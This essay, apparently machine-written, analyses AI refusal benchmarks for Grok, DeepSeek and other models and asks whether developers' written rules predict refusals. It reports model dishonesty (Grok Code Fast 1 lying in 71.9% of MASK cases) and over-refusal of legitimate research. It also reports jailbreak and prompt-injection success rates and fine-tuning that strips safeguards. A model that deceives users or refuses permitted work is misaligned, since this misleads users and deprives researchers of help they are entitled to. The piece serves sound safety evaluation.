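SpaceXAI's self-harm test is stricter than its other refusal tests, because a model also fails if it refuses without directing the user to help or does not recognise an implied crisis. Grok 4.6 failed in 0.84% of cases and Grok 4.5 in 0.50%. Common Sense Media, which tested older versions, found that Grok responded properly only to the most explicit statements about self-harm.

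### Refusal of all dangerous biology and chemistry questions

Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the biology and chemistry questions in SpaceXAI's internal sets of dangerous questions. Grok 4.5 had refused 97.9% of the biology questions and 96.7% of the chemistry questions, with all safeguards switched on. Scale AI, an outside company, ran a similar test on radiological and nuclear questions, and both models scored 97.9%.

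SpaceXAI does not say how many questions are in its test sets, but Grok 4.5's scores imply a minimum. A score of 97.9% requires at least 47 questions (46 refusals out of 47), and 96.7% requires at least 30 (29 out of 30). The sets may be much larger, but if they are that small, the improvement to 100% amounts to one more refusal in each. A model that would refuse only 88% of all such chemistry questions could still refuse 30 out of 30 by chance.

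The 100% score also covers only the dangerous questions. The sets include harmless questions, but SpaceXAI reports no results for them, so the score does not show whether the model refuses those too.

Another result in the card suggests that Grok 4.6 is very cautious about biology. It refused 90.7% of the highest-risk questions in an internal set called BioUseBench, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI describes these questions as non-malicious but potentially useful for dangerous work. Honest researchers would presumably ask some of them, so it is hard to say whether the refusals are desirable.

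xAI had published more detail about its safeguards for Grok 4.1. The input filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and none of those for chemical knowledge. When the requests contained a prompt injection (text designed to mislead the filter or the model), it missed 20% and 12%. The 3% is within the limit of 1 in 20 in xAI's framework at the time, while the 20% is well outside it. But the limit applied to answers from the whole system, and the model may have refused many of the requests that the filter let through.

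### LatchBio's test of disguised tasks

LatchBio, a San Francisco company that builds biology benchmarks, found a much lower refusal rate for Grok 4.6. The company used a benchmark from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), published in July. Fourteen specialists wrote 46 "red-team" tasks, which look like ordinary research but hide a biological hazard, and 61 routine tasks based on published studies.

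The hazard is usually in an attached data file, not in the text of the request. In one published example, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence file reveals that the protein is a toxin. In one routine task, the user asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom research. A filter that blocks requests containing the word "toxin" would stop the antivenom work but allow the request to produce the toxin.

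xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), dated 1 September, gives the main figures. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model in the test to exceed 50% on both.

xAI says that LatchBio combined the two rates into a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either rate is low. For Grok 4.6 the ordinary formula gives:

2 × 59.2 × 64.8 / (59.2 + 64.8) = 61.9

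A model that refused everything would score 100% on the disguised tasks and 0% on the routine ones, giving a simple average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 0%. xAI reports 62.1% for Grok 4.6, averaged over the programs ("harnesses") LatchBio used to run the model. The small difference probably comes from weighting. If each of the 107 tasks counts equally, the 61 routine tasks have more influence than the 46 disguised ones, and the same two rates give 62.3%.

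xAI also claims that Grok 4.6 refuses dangerous tasks more reliably than any other model tested. That is true of the balance between the two rates but doubtful for refusal alone. In the July results of Wintermute and colleagues, the refusal rate for disguised tasks went as high as 62%, and Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest. They were also the strictest on routine tasks, where refusals reached 74%. If one Opus configuration produced both figures, its harmonic mean would be only about 37%.

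The test used only 46 disguised tasks, and another 46 of the same kind could easily have given a refusal rate 14 percentage points higher or lower. It is therefore more certain that Grok 4.6 leads than that it refuses more than half of such tasks.

### How 100% and 59.2% can both be true

SpaceXAI asked questions that were plainly dangerous, or at least worded that way. The danger in LatchBio's tasks is in the files, so to refuse one, the model must open the file, identify the biology and work out what the user would gain. Grok 4.6 could refuse every dangerous question and still carry out about 19 of the 46 disguised tasks because it did not detect the hazard.

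The two tests may have examined different versions of Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI last revised its card on 17 August. LatchBio tested the version SpaceXAI was serving after that date, and calls it a significant improvement on the versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested before. SpaceXAI had evidently changed the model without giving it a new number. The card's 100% is for the release version, which would probably have scored below 59.2% on the disguised tasks.

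Because these tasks hide the user's intent, Grok does not necessarily break xAI's written rule by carrying one out. The 59.2% is better understood as a measure of how well Grok detects danger.

LatchBio reports that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself rather than from filters. In one task, the model refused after it detected that a harmless cover story did not match the attached file. In the July tests of other models, most refusals came from filters, often before the model started work. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

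### Earlier Grok versions, funding and access

Earlier versions of Grok did badly on the same benchmark. Wintermute and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.20 and report that Grok and GPT-5.5 refused about 13% of the disguised tasks, or roughly six of the 46. When the researchers instead asked the models to judge whether someone should accept the task, the rate was 14.5% to 19.6%. xAI had reported in its April card for Grok 4.20 that its filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge.

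LatchBio gives no refusal figures for the first version of Grok 4.6. Its *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* reports that in over 10% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that it could not see the data, even after it had listed the files. A model with this fault could hardly find a hazard hidden in a file, so fixing the fault may explain part of the later improvement.

xAI calls LatchBio's September analysis independent, but neither company says who paid for the test or how LatchBio got access to the model. The two companies published their accounts on the same day, and xAI describes how Grok reasoned during the test, so xAI had probably seen detailed results in advance. LatchBio's customer page, *Latch Biosecurity*, offers audits and red-teaming to frontier AI developers, which makes xAI a potential client. The July paper has no funding statement either.

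There are also reasons to trust the result. LatchBio and its partners published the benchmark, including Grok's poor results, before Grok 4.6 existed. They restrict access to the full set of tasks, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them. However, if xAI received records of the earlier Grok 4.6 runs, it could have adjusted the model to these tasks.

The scoring also reflects the benchmark makers' view that current models refuse too much legitimate biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, as saying his daily experience with frontier models is "one of frustration". Someone who cared only about preventing a biological attack would give the disguised tasks far more weight, and might prefer a strict Opus model to Grok 4.6.

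### The Grok Code Fast 1 case

In autumn 2025 The Information reported that xAI had broken its new safety policy with Grok Code Fast 1, as AI Lab Watch had already pointed out. Under that policy, dated 20 August, a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, an honesty test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Six days later, xAI published a model card for Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, which is almost certainly the reported violation. Grok 4's rate was 43%.

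xAI gave its defence in the card itself. It did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The framework did allow exceptions where the benefits of a release outweigh the risks, but xAI did not invoke that clause, and it did not mention the limit next to the result. Elsewhere in the card it acknowledged that the model could serve as a general-purpose chatbot.

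Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of violating the policy and "trying to do so quietly". The claim about quietness is partly fair, since xAI published the number but readers had to compare two documents to find the breach.

xAI suggested that its safety training was partly responsible for the high rate of dishonesty, because the training had taught the model to answer every query that did not clearly express a forbidden intent. A request to say something false is usually not a crime, so a model trained this way may comply. On this account, xAI's effort to avoid over-refusal made the model less honest.

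Grok 4.1 came close to the same limit three months later, at 49% with reasoning on. Grok 4.20's rate was 27%. SpaceXAI reports 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but on a revised test that no longer counts obvious role play as lying.

### DeepSeek's evaluation of R1

DeepSeek published its evaluation of R1 with the model's paper in *Nature*. In that evaluation, the hosted service's filter cut the share of R1's answers that were unsafe from 25.2% to 8.5% on plain questions and from 85.9% to 4.3% on jailbreak prompts.

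The filter also reduced the share of safe answers, meaning those in which R1 engaged with the question and gave neither an unsafe answer nor a bare rejection. On plain questions, this share fell from 69.2% without the filter to 64.2% with it, while the share of unsafe answers fell by nearly 17 percentage points. Under jailbreak, the share of safe answers fell from 12.2% to 8.4%. All the questions concerned some kind of harm, so these figures do not show how often the filter interferes with ordinary use.

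DeepSeek's jailbreak results for the model alone are similar to those of the security firms. For Grok 4, xAI reported a rate of at most 1% under jailbreak, while Holistic AI had found 90% a month earlier. xAI had added safeguards in the meantime, and the two tests used different attacks. xAI published refusal results only for the model with safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the low rate comes from the refusal policy in the system prompt.

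The two developers report fairly similar figures for their products as people use them. R1 with its filter gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of plain questions, and Grok 4.1 with reasoning on answered 7% of harmful questions. The questions and the standards for judging answers differ too much to say which model was safer.

R1's test results with filtering do not apply to downloaded copies of the model. Guo and colleagues warn that users can also weaken the built-in protections of these copies by further training. xAI's figures for Grok 4 and its successors do not have this problem, because people use those models through services that xAI can update.

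DeepSeek's model card for V4 contains no equivalent evaluation, so its newest models have no developer refusal results to compare with CAISI's. Fangcun AI and Concordia AI also published tests in autumn 2026, but these mostly cover how AI agents behave, not whether models refuse harmful requests.

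## Whether written rules explain the differences

If written rules explain how models behave, models should refuse more harmful requests when their developer's documents give more weight to preventing harm. Better results for developers with stricter documents on the same test would support the claim, as would a rise in refusals after a developer tightened its rules. Strict models from developers that have written little would be evidence against it, as would large differences between models that share a document.

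The claim is that a developer's written rules predict its model's refusals, which is weaker than claiming that they cause them. A company that cares about misuse may write a careful policy and separately train its model to refuse harmful requests.

### Models scored against published specifications

The most direct studies check a model's answers against a behaviour specification. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpecEval* with documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which they divided into 46, 49 and 23 statements respectively. They used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts and kept 20 for each statement. A model from the same developer then judged whether each answer complied, since a company's models should at least satisfy its own rules when its own model is the judge. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

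Google's score is hard to interpret because the team used rules that DeepMind wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, and Google may never have trained Gemini on them.

Ahmed and colleagues also scored the models against other companies' documents, and Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Anthropic presumably did not train Claude on a rival's rules, so a model can follow rules it was not trained on. The 16 models tested included DeepSeek-V3 but not Grok. DeepSeek had no specification of its own, so the team could score its model only against rivals' rules.

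Many of the statements do not concern refusal (one is that the model should be "rationally optimistic"), and the judges sometimes read them too literally. For example, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's document calls for generic advice and a disclaimer in emergencies.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable aims, and compared the answers of 12 models, including Grok 4. Five of the models were OpenAI models that share one specification. At least one of these five gave an answer that broke the specification or was doubtful under it on 23.9% of 1,000 random requests, and on 82.1% of 1,000 requests chosen because the five disagreed strongly.

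Some of these failures come from the written rules themselves. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information, so when a request could come from a researcher or a criminal, both helping and refusing can break a rule. xAI's aims conflict over the same kind of request. The models used as judges also disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, while OpenAI's o3 flagged only 35.5%.

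Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet departed from the other models most often, for opposite reasons. Claude refused requests that other models treated as harmless. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a comedy routine about suicide with no warnings, and Grok 4 also told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. These results are weak evidence about Grok's refusals because most of the requests were not harmful and several of the researchers worked for Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

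### Eight developers on one test

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, checked whether eight developers had published a detailed specification of how their models should behave by November 2025. Its *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) lists one from OpenAI and a 2023 constitution from Anthropic, but none from the other six.

Half a year later, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested models from all eight on biology in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 15 openly harmful requests about dangerous pathogens and toxins, with no medical or defensive purpose, and sent each one five times. Together, the two sources provide a simple test of the claim.

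| Developer | Detailed specification, November 2025 | Refusals in 75 attempts, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution from 2023 | Four Claude models: 75 each |
| OpenAI | Yes | GPT-5.5: 75; GPT-5.4 Mini: 8 |
| xAI | None | Grok 4.20: 75 |
| Google | None | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 72; Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: 34 |
| Z.ai | None | GLM-5: 55 |
| Alibaba | None | Qwen3 Next: 36 |
| DeepSeek | None | R1: 11; V3.2: 1 |
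| Meta | None | Llama 3.3: 1 |

A developer's written specification is a poor predictor of how often its models refuse in these tests. Refusals ranged from 1 to 75 among developers without a specification, and OpenAI's two models differed by 67 refusals under the same one.

Written rules explain the differences better if only what a developer has written about the subject being tested is counted. xAI has no full specification, but its framework in force that spring had detailed rules on biological weapons, and Grok refused every request. DeepSeek had written no such rule for its models, and they refused very few requests. Grok has also done worse where xAI's rules are less specific, as on the malicious agent tasks in xAI's own tests. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Grok 4.1 Fast failed on 33.1% of prompts and had the highest average severity of seven models. Some of those failures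 occurred while it was playing a romantic companion, a role that xAI's framework does not mention.

A specific rule may predict refusals of the requests it names, even if the general tone of a company's documents predicts little. This pattern comes from only a few tests, and biology may simply be the subject where filters are easiest to build.

Grok 4.20 refused all 75 harmful attempts, but it did not refuse everything. Weidener and colleagues also sent the models research questions about dangerous pathogens and toxins, and matching questions about harmless human proteins. Grok's refusal rate was 78.7 percentage points higher for the dangerous group, the widest gap of any model. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also refused all 75 harmful attempts, but it refused about 95% of the research questions too.

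Fifteen requests is a small sample. If a model always responds to a given request in the same way, 75 refusals are no stronger evidence than 15 out of 15, a result that a model refusing 80% of such requests would produce about once in 28 tries (0.8^15 ≈ 0.035). The gap between Grok and DeepSeek is far too large for this to matter. The system prompt might matter more, because it told every model to answer "as completely as possible". When the team varied that prompt for five models on a sample of the research questions, refusal rates for the non-Anthropic models, including R1, changed by at least 27 percentage points.

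### Grades, laws and policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine developers on their written safety frameworks and on the harm their products currently do.

| Developer | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
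| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

On the index's own number scale, the framework and harm grades have a correlation of 0.70, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. With nine developers, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about once in 27 tries. But the top three companies account for nearly all of it, and the correlation among the other six is only 0.12. xAI has a better framework grade than DeepSeek but a worse harm grade.

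In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the harm grade combined safety benchmarks with matters such as privacy and watermarking, so it is not a refusal rate. The same institute also assigns both grades, so a good general impression of a company could raise both.

The Future of Life Institute's full July report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It cites the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, which are weak evidence of how their models handle refusals.

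Other researchers have based tests on laws and policies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) took its risk categories from government regulations and company policies and covered 22 models from ten organisations. Claude models refused most often, which fits Anthropic's early constitution, but no model refused consistently in all 45 categories. A more recent index, EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, draws partly on European Union law and human-rights rulings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 70 out of 100, Grok 4.1 Fast 66 and the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 60. If written refusal rules were the main influence on these scores, xAI's models should be ahead of DeepSeek's, though the gaps are small and the index averages four different measures.

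A developer's rules for users are even less useful for predicting its model's safety test results. Meta publishes a use policy for Llama, yet Cisco's attack succeeded on 48 of 50 requests to Llama 3.1.

### Why two developers cannot settle the question

Comparing only xAI and DeepSeek could not establish a correlation between strict documents and strict models, because two points always lie on a straight line. The correlation would be exactly 1 if the developer with the stricter documents also had the stricter models, and exactly -1 if it had the laxer ones. Even if documents had no effect on behaviour, a comparison of two developers would show a positive correlation about half the time.

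The comparison between Grok and DeepSeek also depends on when the models were tested. In February 2025, Holistic AI's jailbreaks worked more often on Grok 3 than on DeepSeek's R1. By May 2026, Grok 4.20 was refusing biology requests that DeepSeek's models answered. The companies also differ in their legal duties and in whether they publish their models' weights, and either difference could produce a gap in test results that might be mistaken for an effect of their written rules.

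When Grok 3 launched, xAI's framework was still a draft and did not cover that model. Grok 3's failures therefore cannot show that xAI's rules were ineffective or that a written rule would have helped.

The results in *FlagEval Findings Report* don't settle whether written rules explain the differences. On its 120 harmful prompts, the harmful request succeeded 50.0% of the time with Grok 3 mini and 18.3% with the July 2025 version of Grok 4. DeepSeek's models barely changed over a similar period, from 30.8% for the March 2025 version of V3 to 28.3% for V3.1. The contrast could reflect written rules, since xAI was writing them in those months and DeepSeek was not. But Grok 4 also predates the finished framework, and Grok 3 mini is a smaller model. The report was published in September, so safeguards that xAI added in August may also have improved Grok 4's result.

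Better evidence would have to cover more developers, with documents that outsiders can compare. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications. Regular reports would show whether a model's behaviour changes when its specification changes.

### Other explanations

Differences between models from the same developer are the best evidence that safety training matters. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 0.33% of harmful requests when no attack was used, while a variant, V3.2-Speciale, answered 11.67%. Under attack, the rates rose to 9.6% and 45.33%. DeepSeek had published no refusal rule for either model, so its documents cannot explain the gap. Training probably explains it, and probably also explains the difference between V3 and R1. Developers rarely disclose how much safety training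 a model receives, so nobody can compare the amounts directly.

More training of this kind may produce general caution instead of better judgement. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.836 between how often models refuse harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Grok seems to have moved in this direction. On the over-refusal tests in *aiXamine* (2026), where a higher score means fewer needless refusals, Grok 3 scored 94.4, Grok 4 88.3, Grok 4.1 88.2 and R1 91.5. The later Grok models refused needlessly more often than R1 on these tests, even though xAI has written repeatedly that it wants to avoid over-refusal and DeepSeek has made no such promise.

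A refusal can come from a software filter around the model. Weidener and colleagues report that all of the Claude models' refusals of the 15 harmful biology requests came from a filter in the service. The team accessed other developers' models through outside hosts, so R1 and V3.2 probably ran without DeepSeek's filter. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a case where Microsoft's filter blocked a question about hunting a person before OpenAI's o4-mini could answer it. A tester who recorded only the refusal would wrongly attribute it to OpenAI's training. *UniSAFE* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found no sign of working filters in the open models, while commercial services did block requests.

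Publishing a model's weights does not determine how the model behaves. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has open weights, refused 67 of the 75 attempts in RefusalBench, while Amazon's Nova Pro, which is closed, refused seven.

Closed models can also lose their safeguards if their developers let customers train them further. Murphy and colleagues, at the research group FAR.AI, did this to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and a smaller model derived from R1. Before this training, all four refused almost all of a standard set of harmful requests, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. OpenAI and Anthropic had written far more than DeepSeek about their models' behaviour, but this made no visible difference to this weakness. A company can still add a filter to a closed model or withdraw it, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people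 have already downloaded.

The evidence that haste explains the differences is circumstantial. Grok 4's missing model card and the filters that appeared within days of its launch suggest that xAI was still working on safeguards after release, but the company may equally have been reacting to faults that its own tests had missed. Haste is a poor explanation for V3.2. DeepSeek released it long after the criticism of R1, and it refused even fewer of the biology requests than R1 had.

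The same model can look careful or reckless depending on the tester's choices. DeepSeek V3.2 answered almost none of the plain requests in *ForesightSafety Bench*, gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the questions in a large Chinese test, and refused one attempt in 75 on biology. Grok 4's jailbreak score in *FlagEval Findings Report* was 5.2%, while Holistic AI's jailbreaks worked on it 90% of the time. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the small Llama 3.1 model complied with 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate in the study, though Cisco's attacks had worked on the largest Llama 3.1 almost every time.

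Murphy and colleagues also found that the differences between models varied a lot with the jailbreak. Even over-refusal rankings changed when *SSP-Bench* replaced fixed questions with newly generated ones. Models moved by an average of 2.65 places, and one moved by seven. The choice of test explains more of the conflict between published results than any other factor here, but it cannot explain gaps between models on a single test, such as the one between Grok 4.20 and V3.2.

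Comparing a model from early 2025 with one from 2026 exaggerates differences between developers if models improve with time, as Grok did. But newer models are not always stricter. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that the second generation of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 12% of unsafe requests, while the third answered 35%.

### Whether refusals reduce harm

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests does little good, because the danger comes from the model's abilities and the training leaves those in place. If they are right, all this matters less, and a company that skips such training would not be neglecting safety, since the training only gives the appearance of safety.

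There is little evidence to settle the matter, and Murphy and colleagues call it mixed. They write that models have contributed to terrorism and suicide, but that people also have many ways to do such harm without AI. Weidener and colleagues consider it an open question whether strict filters in biology stop attackers or mainly obstruct researchers. The effect on researchers is easier to see, because a single refusal can halt an automated project that depends on the model at every step.

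xAI cannot easily use the theatre argument in its own defence. It wrote in its February 2025 draft that advanced models without safeguards "could lower the barrier to entry" for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. With Grok 4, it relied on safeguards to prevent such misuse and did not claim that the model lacked the knowledge. If those safeguards fail, the protection that xAI itself named has failed, whatever its critics think refusals are worth.

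The argument is also much weaker for everyday harms such as fraud and self-harm, which do not require an exceptionally capable model. A refusal that delays someone in a crisis may help even if they could find the same information by searching online.
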